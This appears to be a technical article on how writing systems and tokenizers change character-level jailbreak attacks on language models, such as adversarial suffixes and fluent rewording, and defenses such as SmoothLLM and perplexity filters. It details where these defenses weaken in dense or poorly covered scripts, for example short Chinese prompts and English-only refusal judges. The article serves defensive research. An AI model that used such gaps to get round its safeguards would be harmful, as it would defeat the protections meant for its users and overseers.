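# How writing systems and tokenizers affect character-level attacks on language models and the defenses against them

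## Characters, bytes and tokens, and the attacks and defenses tested on English

A large language model processes numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits text into tokens and gives the model a number for each. A token can be as small as part of a character or as large as a whole word. Many attacks exploit this step. To get an answer the model was trained to refuse, an attacker may misspell a word, swap a letter for a look-alike, or append a string of near-gibberish found by a search program. Many defenses also act on characters, by scrambling a few of them, splitting the text into different tokens, or blocking a prompt that looks too improbable. Researchers have tested most of these attacks and defenses on English in ASCII, a 128-character set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

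Tuning one of these defenses on English prompts means choosing numeric settings, such as changing one character in ten or blocking everything above a certain score. It is unclear which of these settings still mean the same thing for prompts in Thai, Hindi or Chinese, because a "character" in Hindi is a different kind of unit from a character in English, and a token may be a whole word in one language and a third of a letter in another.

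### One greeting in three scripts

OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), printed a short greeting in 20 languages, with each version's token counts under the company's earlier tokenizer and the new one. Here are three of these versions at every level, from what a reader sees to what the model receives.

| | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapheme clusters | 82 | 34 | 60 |
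| Code points | 82 | 34 | 87 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 82 | 84 | 219 |
| Tokens, earlier tokenizer | 27 | 34 | 90 |
| Tokens, GPT-4o tokenizer | 24 | 24 | 31 |

A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character. A code point is the number that Unicode, the universal character standard, assigns to one character or mark. In English, each cluster is one code point. Hindi uses the Devanagari script, which writes most vowels as marks on a consonant. Each mark has its own code point, so मे ("me") is one cluster but two code points. The count of 60 clusters depends on the software used, because some programs split joined consonants and count 63.

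Computers store code points as bytes, nearly always using the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for an ASCII character, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, three for Devanagari, Thai and most Chinese characters, and four for emoji and rarer characters. This is why the Hindi greeting takes more than twice as many bytes as the English one, even though it has fewer visible characters.

Changing one character in ten means about eight edits in English and three in Chinese. In Hindi it means six edits if the programmer counted clusters and nine if they counted code points. Most programming languages don't count clusters by default.

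In the token rows, the earlier tokenizer needed 90 tokens for 87 Hindi code points, so some tokens must hold less than a complete character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case byte by byte. The opening word of the Rigveda, a Sanskrit text, has nine code points and 27 bytes. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, cl100k, splits it into 12 tokens. The first token holds only two of the first letter's three bytes, so on its own it is not a character anyone could read or type.

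### Where tokens come from

Most current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a training corpus into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the toy corpus "she_shakes_shoes". The pair "s h" occurs three times and merges first, followed by "_ sh" and then "e s". These three merges reduce the 16 characters to nine tokens.

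The toy example also shows what a character edit does. With those three merges, "_shoes" becomes three tokens: "_sh", "o", "es". Changing the "h" to a "k" produces five: "_", "s", "k", "o", "es". Misspelling attacks and character-scrambling defenses both depend on breaking a familiar chunk into fragments in this way. In a language that barely appeared in the corpus, the tokenizer never learned such merges, so the text is already in fragments before anyone edits it.

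Tokenizers differ in how they handle characters missing from the corpus. A byte-level tokenizer builds all its tokens from the 256 possible bytes, so it can encode any input, but its tokens can split characters. A byte-fallback tokenizer keeps whole characters in its regular vocabulary and uses single bytes only for characters it lacks. Firestone and colleagues classify OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen, OLMo and Llama 3 as byte-level, and Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and Gemma 1 to 3 as byte-fallback. Because Llama switched between generations, results for Llama 2 and Llama 3 concern different kinds of tokenizer.

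Some older designs have no bytes to fall back on and replace each stretch of text they can't encode with a single unknown token. This makes token counts misleading, because failures lower them. Churchill and Skiena find that T5, a Google model from 2019, encodes Chinese in 0.29 tokens for every English token, and they read this as efficiency, which it almost certainly isn't. Their inventory of T5's vocabulary lists only ten characters that take three bytes in UTF-8, and practically all Chinese characters take three, so the tokenizer is presumably replacing whole runs of Chinese with unknown tokens. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found the same problem with Tucano, a Brazilian model whose tokenizer turns up to half of a text in a non-Latin script into unknown tokens, and withheld the figures for those languages. On such a model, someone testing an attack could replace one Chinese character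 with another without changing the model's input.

### Cuts before the merging, and clean-up before the cuts

Before BPE runs, a pre-tokenization rule almost always splits the text into word-like pieces, and BPE cannot merge across the splits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most tokenizers "New York" can therefore never become one token, however common it is.

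A widely copied rule from GPT-2 defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. This is only a quirk for English, but it does real damage for much of South and Southeast Asia. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*) discovered this while building a Nepali tokenizer that was not improving. Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule cuts a word at every vowel sign and splits the six code points of "nepālī" into six separate pieces.

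The team trained two tokenizers on identical text, one with the old rule and one with a new rule that counts marks as part of a word. The old rule produced 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the new one 1.58. Raising the share of Nepali in the training corpus from 5% to 95% changed the count by 1.7% under the old rule and by 33.9% under the new one. More Nepali text could not fix the old rule's fault because the rule splits words before the tokenizer learns from the text.

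The old rule affects all 17 of the scripts and languages of this type that Regmi and colleagues checked, Thai most of all, but not Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese text. Everyday Arabic omits its short-vowel marks and is barely affected, but when the team restored the marks to a sentence, the old rule produced 6.5 times as many pieces as the repaired one. Of the 1,345 widely downloaded text-generation models whose tokenizers they could classify, 63% use the old rule. That figure measures exposure, since many of those models may only ever process English.

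Some tokenizers first normalize the text, rewriting equivalent character sequences into one form. Unicode defines several such forms. NFC merges a letter and its accent into a single code point where one exists, so the two ways of typing "é" become identical. NFKC does this and also replaces stylistic variants, such as full-width or circled letters, with plain characters. XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, applies NFKC, but many other models do not, so the same stylized text can reach one model as plain letters and another unchanged.

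Neither form accounts for differences in spelling. Hindi speakers write "andar" ("inside") either with a consonant letter for the "n" or with a dot above the line. Both spellings are normal, but Unicode treats them as different text. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (Brahma, Karthika and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that unifies such pairs, and the rule changed 4.36% of the words in a standard test set across 17 Indian languages. A user can therefore produce a different token sequence without making a typo or attempting an attack, and a defense that treats unusual tokens as a warning sign has to allow for this.

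### Fragmentation, and what to divide by

Fragmentation is the number of tokens a tokenizer produces for a given amount of text, usually per word. The figures below are for o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. The Nepali figure comes from Regmi and colleagues, and the rest come from *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026).

| Language | Script | Tokens per word |
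|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 2.32 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 |
| N'Ko | N'Ko | 10.87 |

These numbers depend on both the language and the tokenizer. Nepali takes 2.32 tokens per word here, 6.98 with cl100k and 10.97 with GPT-2's tokenizer, while English stays between 1.2 and 1.3 on all three. The numbers also go out of date quickly. On Churchill and Skiena's measure, a Hindi sentence took 7.5 times as many tokens as its English translation with GPT-2's tokenizer, 4.8 times with GPT-3.5's and 1.6 times with GPT-4o's. A 2023 experiment on Hindi prompts may therefore reflect heavy token splitting that a newer model mostly avoids. For Amharic, heavy splitting probably persists in newer models other than Gemma 4 and Llama 4, whose tokenizers handle the language far better.

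Tokens per word has no agreed meaning in Thai, which puts spaces between phrases, or in Chinese and Japanese, which put none between words. Regmi and colleagues leave the value blank for such languages and give tokens per 100 characters instead. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, counts tokens per word for Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari, per character for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and per syllable for Tibetan. The resulting values of 0.37 for Thai with Gemma 3 and 1.3 for English with OpenAI's gpt-oss don't show that Thai is tokenized more efficiently, because the first is tokens per character and the second is tokens per word. Gubler warns that values from different languages are not comparable.

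Tokens per word can be a misleading measure even in languages that put spaces between words. For Amharic on GPT-4o's tokenizer, Somide reports a premium over English of 7.36 and Churchill and Skiena report 5.91, though both used versions of the same translated corpus. Most of the gap probably arises because Somide compares tokens per word, Churchill and Skiena compare tokens per sentence, and Amharic packs into one word what English spreads over several. The sentence ratio better predicts the length of a prompt with a given meaning. Neither ratio measures how many tokens one character edit will change, which is often what matters for a character-level defense.

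### The attacks and defenses

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. An automated search typically finds it by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish, and small changes can often disable it.

Perturbation defenses, of which SmoothLLM is the best known, make several copies of the prompt, randomly alter some characters in each, run the model on all of them and combine the answers. Because adversarial suffixes are brittle, the alterations are expected to break them while leaving an honest request legible.

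A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how improbable a prompt is, token by token, and blocks the prompt if its average score is too high. Ordinary English scores low and most adversarial suffixes score high. The score for ordinary Amharic has to be measured separately.

Retokenization keeps every character of a prompt but splits the text into different tokens. Each tokenizer has a canonical tokenization, the split it produces by default, and an adversarial suffix may depend on that exact split and fail under another. Defenders usually retokenize by undoing some merges at random, but a Hindi prompt already split into nearly single bytes has few merges to undo.

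Two rates summarize how well attacks and defenses work. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a defense blocks. Evaluating a defense requires both, since a filter that blocks every prompt brings the attack success rate to zero. Both rates are harder to rely on across languages. A person or program must judge whether each answer is harmful, and a judge that is accurate in English may be inaccurate in Wolof. A false positive rate measured on English prompts applies only to English speakers.

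### Four things that vary together

If an attack succeeds more often in Amharic than in English on the same model, the cause could be the script, meaning how many code points make up a visible character, how many bytes each takes, and whether spaces separate words. It could be tokenizer coverage, meaning how well the tokenizer's vocabulary and splitting rules fit the language. It could be the amount of training data, which affects how well the model understands Amharic, with or without altered characters. Or it could be the amount of safety training, meaning how many examples of refusing harmful requests the developer supplied in Amharic. All four differ between English and Amharic, so comparing the two attack success rates cannot separate their effects.

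How well a tokenizer covers a language depends on more than the script. Amharic has one script, yet in Somide's figures its premium over English ranges from 2.47 with Gemma 4's tokenizer to 9.68 with cl100k. A language in a familiar script can also be covered poorly. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with tone marks, had the highest premium of their languages on GPT-4o's tokenizer, ahead of Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic. Script still matters a good deal. Churchill and Skiena's corpus includes Tamasheq, a Berber language, in both Tifinagh and Latin scripts. Of the languages they plotted, Tamasheq shows the steepest fall in premium between scripts, from Tifinagh to Latin.

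The effects of coverage and training data are harder to separate, but Somide found that across 15 African languages, GPT-4o's accuracy on three benchmarks had essentially no correlation with its tokenizer's premium, the number of tokens per word relative to English (r = 0.04). The model averaged 37% on Wolof, which needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, and 59% on Amharic, which needs 7.36 times as many. Somide attributes this to the model seeing more Amharic than Wolof in training, which is plausible, but the study did not measure it. Amharic is also the only one of the 15 languages in a non-Latin script, so the contrast depends heavily on a single language.

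Safety training is the least visible of the four because developers seldom publish how much they did in each language. Its effect can also be hard to infer from attack success rates. Attacks succeed easily in Swahili if a model understands the language well but has seen few refusals in it. In Wolof, the success rate may be low only because the model understands the language too poorly to give a useful harmful answer.

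Two simple experiments do little to isolate the effect of script or tokenizer. The first is to respell a Hindi prompt in Latin letters. This changes the tokens as well as the script, and the model was probably trained on a different amount of romanized Hindi than of Hindi in Devanagari, with a different number of refusals in it. The second is to compare two released models. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 differ in training data, training length and architecture as well as in tokenizer, so they trained 14 models that differ only in the tokenizer. None of the 14 was trained to refuse, so comparing them can show how a tokenizer affects how well a model handles damaged text, but not how it affects refusals.

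## Random character changes as a defense: what the method and its guarantee assume about the script

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. Several of the formula's inputs are counts of characters, so they change with the script. We can therefore calculate part of the script's effect on this defense without running a model.

### How the defense works, and what it did in English

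*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the brittleness of adversarial suffixes. The defense alters the whole prompt, so it can be applied without first determining whether there is a suffix or where it is.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each copy. A "swap" overwrites the characters at random positions with characters drawn from a fixed alphabet. An "insert" adds a random character after each chosen position. A "patch" overwrites one continuous run of characters. The model answers every copy, and a judge, which can be a list of phrases or another model, marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

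The main test used suffixes from GCG, a search that uses the target model's gradients to choose tokens. Without a defense, these suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With swaps and more than six copies, success fell below 1% on both. With only two copies and 10% of characters swapped, it fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

SmoothLLM is much less effective against fluent attacks. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request in ordinary prose until the target complies. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six newer open models and found no benefit, with an average success rate of 13.3% undefended and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.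 The defense is therefore suited to brittle strings, and the discussion of script below concerns only those.

The defense also lowers accuracy for honest users. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, changing 5% of characters in each of 20 copies took Llama 2 from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps. On OpenBookQA, swaps took it from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would score. Later users of the defense tend to change 10% of characters, twice the rate in these tests. Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that restored normal performance by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt when the vote comes out safe. Taken literally, that rule would give an attacker the undefended answer just when the defense had worked, so the description probably reverses the two outcomes.

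The team also attacked its own defense. GCG needs gradients, which the vote doesn't provide. Averaging gradients over the altered copies failed because changing a character can change the number of tokens, so the gradients from different copies no longer line up. The team then used a stand-in for the defense that changes random tokens instead of random characters, and suffixes optimized against it did no better than ordinary ones. This is modest evidence for the defense, since the stand-in applies a different kind of noise. The size of the difference depends on the language, because a token usually holds several characters in English but may hold only part of one in Hindi.

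### The guarantee

For an attack prompt made of a request followed by a suffix, Robey and colleagues call the suffix *k-unstable* if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters are changed and works whenever fewer are.

A prompt of $m$ characters receives $M = qm$ swaps, rounded down. They land at random, some in the request and some in the suffix, which has $m_S$ characters. The request has the other $r = m - m_S$. The chance that exactly $i$ swaps hit the suffix is the chance of drawing $i$ red balls in $M$ draws from an urn of $m$ balls, $m_S$ of them red:

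$$h_i=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{r}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

A swap can also put back the character that was already there, with probability $1/v$ for an alphabet of $v$ characters, so it makes a real change with probability $p = 1 - 1/v$. If $i$ swaps hit the suffix, the chance that at least $k$ of them make a real change is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{i-j}.$$

The probability $\alpha$ that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model adds up these cases:

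$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{M}h_i\,c_i.$$

The vote comes out safe if at most half of the $N$ copies jailbreak the model. With $u$ for the number that do, the probability of a safe vote is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{u}(1-\alpha)^{u}\,\alpha^{N-u}.$$

*SmoothLLM* misprints the first term of $h_i$, using $M$ instead of $m_S$. With $M$, $\alpha$ would be practically zero for the paper's average prompt. Pratap and colleagues repeat the error, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) print the term correctly in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

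The vote pushes the probability of a safe result closer to 0 or 1 than $\alpha$ is. With ten copies, the vote is safe more than 99.9% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and less than 0.01% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The guarantee also requires $k \le M$, so it doesn't apply if the defense makes fewer changes than the suffix can withstand.

The definition of k-instability keeps the request intact and changes only the suffix, but the defense changes characters in both. The proof treats these cases as the same, which makes this step less rigorous than the rest. The difference may not matter much in English, where a request is usually still readable with a tenth of its letters wrong.

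### Three prompts at a rate of 10%

The guarantee formally requires every character of the prompt to belong to the alphabet from which the defense draws its replacements. Robey and colleagues used Python's `string.printable`, whose 100 characters are the ten digits, the 52 upper- and lower-case Latin letters, 32 punctuation marks and symbols, and six kinds of white space. It doesn't include "é", curly quotation marks or Chinese characters, so strictly the guarantee does not cover most French prompts.

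That defect is easy to fix, because enlarging the alphabet changes only $v$, which hardly affects the result. The harder problem is that $m$, $m_S$, $M$ and $k$ are all measured in characters.

The table shows the corrected formula's results for three prompts, with 10% of characters swapped, $v = 100$ and ten copies. The first has the average lengths of Robey and colleagues' attack prompts for Llama 2. The second has the same content in a script that needs a third as many characters. The third pairs the shorter request with the original ASCII suffix.

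| Prompt | Characters | In the suffix | Swaps | $k$ | $\alpha$ | Chance of a safe vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 168 | 95 | 16 | 5 | 0.991 | above 0.9999 |
| Dense script | 56 | 32 | 5 | 5 | 0.050 | below 0.0001 |
| Dense script | 56 | 32 | 5 | 4 | 0.270 | 0.10 |
| Dense script | 56 | 32 | 5 | 3 | 0.626 | 0.87 |
| Dense script | 56 | 32 | 5 | 2 | 0.895 | 0.9998 |
| Dense request, ASCII suffix | 119 | 95 | 11 | 5 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

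In English, about nine of the 16 swaps land in the suffix on average, and five are enough to break it. In the dense script, the defense makes only five swaps. If the suffix still takes five changes to break ($k = 5$), all five swaps have to land in it, and the guarantee becomes very weak. If two changes are enough ($k = 2$), the guarantee is nearly as good as in English. Lowering $k$ by three is therefore enough to move the prompt from almost certainly unsafe to almost certainly safe.

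For Chinese, there are reasonable arguments for a $k$ of about 2 and for a $k$ of about 5. If a suffix breaks once a certain share of its characters has changed, $k$ should be about 2, because five characters out of 95 is about 5%, and 5% of 32 characters rounds up to two. But GCG chooses tokens, so a suffix may instead break once a certain number of its tokens have changed. A swap usually damages about one token in either language, though that token holds several characters in English and only one or two in Chinese. $k$ would then stay near 5 while the number of swaps falls by two thirds. Nobody has measured which is right, and the formula can't settle it because it takes $k$ as an assumption.

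Some real text is less dense than a third as many characters as English would imply. The Chinese version of the GPT-4o greeting had 41% as many characters as the English. At that ratio, the 168-character prompt would have 69 or 70 characters. For $k = 5$ and a suffix of 39 characters, $\alpha$ is 0.16 at 69 characters and 0.31 at 70, because the seventieth character raises the number of swaps from six to seven. This rounding has a negligible effect in long English prompts.

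The defense can have no effect on very short prompts. It makes four swaps in each copy of "How do I get to the nearest train station", which has 41 characters. It makes none in the Chinese equivalent, 怎么去最近的火车站, which has nine characters, so every copy is identical to the original.

The prompt with the ASCII suffix is the reassuring case, and it is realistic, since an attacker could attach a published English suffix to a Chinese request. The suffix supplies most of the characters, so most swaps hit it. About two of the 11 swaps fall on the 24-character request, but the high $\alpha$ covers only the suffix and doesn't measure whether the model can still read the request.

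### What a random Latin letter does to other scripts

An English word with one wrong letter is usually still recognizable. For example, readers can tell that "trkin station" means "train station". Randomly changing a character has a different effect in each of the scripts below, and an engineer who turns on the defense for a multilingual product gets all of these effects without choosing them.

A Chinese character is usually a whole word or half of one. The word for "train", 火车, consists of "fire" and "vehicle", and overwriting either character removes half the word and leaves nothing to guess it from. But random changes damage a smaller share of words in Chinese. At a rate of 10%, they hit about 41% of five-letter English words at least once, compared with 19% of two-character Chinese words. Whether a model handles many lightly damaged words better than a few badly damaged ones would have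 to be tested.

Arabic letters join to their neighbours, and most change shape depending on the letters beside them. Latin letters don't join to them, so replacing an Arabic letter with a Latin one visibly splits the word. This affects a language model less than a reader, because ordinary Arabic text uses the same code point for all of a letter's shapes. Losing the letter itself is more serious, because most Arabic words have a root of three consonants and few other letters. The word for "book", *kitāb*, has only four letters, and three of them are its root.

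In Devanagari, the effect of a swap depends on which code point it replaces. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has six: three consonants, two vowel signs and a mark that joins two of the consonants. Replacing a vowel sign gives something like a misspelling. If a Latin letter replaces the first consonant, Unicode's rules attach the consonant's vowel sign to that letter, producing a grapheme cluster that no one would write. Replacing the joining mark splits one cluster into pieces. A count of changed characters gives all three replacements the same weight.

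In Korean, even the number of characters depends on how the text is stored. Hangul groups its letters into syllable blocks, and Unicode can store a block either as one code point or as its separate letters. 한국어 ("Korean language") is three code points in the first form and eight in the second, though both look identical on screen. A swap replaces a whole syllable of two or three letters in the first form, but only one letter in the second, leaving the rest of the block incomplete. Since $m$, $M$ and $k$ all change with the storage format, a guarantee for Korean would have to specify which normalization is applied before the random changes.

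The open-source toolkit panda-guard does not account for this. Its version of the defense (panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* (2024)) draws replacements from the same 100 ASCII characters, swaps individual code points and makes only three copies of the prompt by default.

### A script-matched alphabet

The obvious fix is to draw each replacement from the same script as the original character. Replacing one Arabic letter with another keeps the word joined up. In Devanagari, the defense could replace consonants with consonants and vowel signs with vowel signs, so every cluster stays well formed. In Hangul, the closest equivalent to an English typo is changing one letter inside the block, such as turning 한 (*han*) into 간 (*gan*), rather than picking at random from the 11,172 possible syllables, many of which Korean never uses.

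Changing the set of replacement characters would barely affect the guarantee. Devanagari has about 33 basic consonants, so a random one matches the original 3% of the time instead of 1%. For the 56-character prompt with $k = 2$, that lowers $\alpha$ from 0.895 to about 0.88. Using ASCII replacements in Chinese text raises $\alpha$ to 0.900, because a Latin letter never matches the original character.

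The formula leaves out the larger effects of the choice of alphabet, and these may conflict. Matched replacements probably leave an honest request easier to read, but they may break an attack less reliably, since a familiar letter disturbs the tokens less than a foreign one. In a script where short words differ by a single letter, a matched replacement can also produce a different real word and change the question without any sign of an error. A Latin letter inside an Arabic word at least gives the model a sign that the text is damaged. Which alphabet works better is an open question for each script, and the answer could differ between ASCII GCG suffixes and suffixes in the language of the request.

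### A vote that recognizes refusals only in English

The judge also assumes that answers are in English. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Panda-guard uses the same short list for its vote. A refusal in Hindi contains none of these phrases, so it counts as a jailbreak.

If the model refuses in Hindi on most copies and complies on a few, the judge marks every answer as a jailbreak, and the defense returns one of them at random. The majority vote then has no effect, and the chance of a safe answer drops to $\alpha$. For the dense prompt with $k = 2$, the failure rate rises from about one in 5,000 to one in ten. An evaluator who scored the returned answers with the same list would record an attack success rate near 100% even if the model had refused every time.

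The list also misclassifies replies in English when the noise is heavy. With 20% of characters swapped, Llama 2 replied to one garbled prompt that it was a series of unrelated words. This reply was not a jailbreak, but it counted as one because it contained no refusal phrase from the list. Robey and colleagues advise keeping q low enough for the prompt to retain its meaning. That limit is unknown for Chinese and Arabic, and the 5% to 10% that suits English may already exceed it.

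### The 2025 certificate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra question k-instability itself. They took GCG and PAIR attacks on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, changed more and more characters, and recorded how often each attack still worked. Success never dropped suddenly to zero at some $k$. It decayed along a curve and levelled off above zero. For GCG and swaps on Llama 2, the fitted curve is

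$$\text{success after } k \text{ changes}\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

Because of the last term, about 1.3% of attacks survive any number of changes, so strictly these suffixes aren't $k$-unstable for any $k$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the shape by assuming that a suffix has a few critical characters and that each change has the same independent chance of hitting one.

Their replacement condition allows for the survivors. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, the altered prompt still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This definition refers to the whole altered prompt, including the damaged request, so it also closes the gap in the original proof. The new bound, with $h_i$ as before, is

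$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{M}h_i.$$

The bound no longer includes the term $c_i$, which depends on the size of the alphabet. This makes it very slightly too generous for ASCII text, because it counts a swap that restores the original character as a change. The bound is exact for ASCII letters swapped into Chinese text.

In the worked example, an organization accepts a 5% chance that an attack survives. The fitted curve falls below 5% at $k = 6$. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and 24 swaps, $\alpha$ is at least 0.93, and ten copies are more than enough to meet the organization's target of 95% safe votes.

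The bound on $\alpha$ still depends on the script in an example a third the size, with 80 characters, a 33-character suffix and eight swaps. It is 0.046 if $k$ stays at 6 and 0.87 if $k$ falls to 2.

$k$ can now be measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that their fitted numbers apply to one pairing of model and attack, and that anyone deploying the defense should fit the curve again. The same procedure would work for a different script. For Chinese, a tester would collect suffixes that succeed on Chinese requests, change one character, then two, then three, and read $k$ off the curve. The jailbreak detector would first have to be reliable in Chinese. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the level at which success flattens out depends partly on how the detector handles a model's answers, and a detector that misses Chinese refusals would raise that level until no $k$ satisfied the condition.

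### Smoothing without character changes

Several later defenses keep the copies and the vote but replace the random character changes. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each copy while preserving its meaning, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. This defense doesn't depend on an alphabet or a character count, but it needs a model that can paraphrase well in the user's language. Some of the rewrites also suit English better than other languages, such as changing verb tense, which Chinese verbs don't mark.

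Self-denoised smoothing hides a share of the tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps. Hiding 30% of the tokens removes whole words in English, but in a language the tokenizer covers poorly it removes fragments of letters, so the model would have to restore missing bytes.

Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt, up to a set number, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version instead of taking a vote. If the adversarial suffix is no longer than that number, one version is the request without the suffix, so the defense detects the request at least as often as the filter alone would. Because the limit is counted in tokens, the guarantee depends on the tokenizer. At the characters-per-token rates of the GPT-4o greeting, 20 tokens cover about 61 English characters but only 19 Hindi code points under OpenAI's earlier tokenizer, and about 68 English characters and 56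 Hindi code points under the newer one. The guarantee is also only as good as the filter's accuracy on requests in the prompt's language.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the vectors that represent the tokens rather than to the characters, so it doesn't insert foreign letters into text in any script. But it smooths only the start of the answer, up to a set number of tokens, which covers fewer words in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

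Searches found no test of SmoothLLM, or of any other smoothing defense, on non-English prompts. The closest studies were two multilingual comparisons of other defenses. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) ran attacks in ten languages and cites SmoothLLM, but it tested only a prompt that has the model check its own answer and a classifier that screens answers. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compares a new detector with 14 existing defenses in ten low-resource languages, but none of the 14 uses smoothing. For now, the only evidence on how well random character changes work in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi or Korean is the arithmetic, which allows either near-certain protection or almost none.

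## Perplexity filters: how token counts and language coverage move the score

A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Its score is an average over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. It also depends on how well the scoring model predicts text in that language. When the filter is applied to a new language, these two factors can push the score in opposite directions.

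### The score and the first filters

For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

With natural logarithms, the sum is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 in 55 adds about 4 nats to the sum. If a text's tokens add 4 nats on average, its perplexity is about 55, the same as if each token were picked at random from 55 equally likely ones.

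In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained almost entirely on English. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG suffixes and compared them with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets, including chat messages, reading-comprehension passages and Python tasks. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts scored above 1,000, which was also roughly the best single threshold. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, and many of those were very short.

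They therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and the prompt's length in tokens, so that a high perplexity counts for less in a short prompt. It caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. Its F2 score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone.

The harmless datasets are overwhelmingly English. Alon and Kamfonas noticed that non-English tokens raised the perplexity scores of short chat messages, but they gave no separate false positive rate for these messages. The length feature also depends on the tokenizer because it counts tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits Hindi into so many tokens that a short Hindi question can have as many as a long English prompt, and so lose the allowance the filter makes for short prompts.

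Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had five small open chat models score the prompts they received. They set each threshold at the highest score of any prompt in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests in English. An unmodified request from that set therefore always passes, and the filter blocks it only if text added by an attacker raises the score above the threshold. They also tested a windowed version that splits the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and blocks it if any chunk scores too high. This prevents a fluent request from lowering the average enough to hide a gibberish ending.

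The plain and windowed filters both caught nearly every GCG prompt. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a mostly English test set, the plain filter blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter used alone. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. The false positive rate can nearly double between scoring models even when the language and tokenizer stay the same. Vicuna and Guanaco share a tokenizer, but the plain filter blocked 11.1% of the instructions with Vicuna and 5.7% with Guanaco.

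### More tokens lower the score, and unfamiliar text raises it

If a text has a total negative log-likelihood of 120 nats and is split into 30 tokens, it averages 4 nats per token and has a perplexity of about 55. Splitting it into 60 tokens lowers the average to 2 nats and the perplexity to about 7, even though the text is equally improbable in both cases.

A scoring model that has seen little of a language assigns its sentences lower probabilities, which raises their total negative log-probability. If that total is 240 nats instead of 120 for the 60-token version, its perplexity is back at 55. At 420 nats, the perplexity is about 1,100, and a threshold of 1,000 would block the text. *Learn and Unlearn* (2024) shows the effect of training data. It examined models trained on fake news in one language and measured their perplexity on the same material in several languages. When the training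 language was German or Armenian, the version in that language had much lower perplexity than the others.

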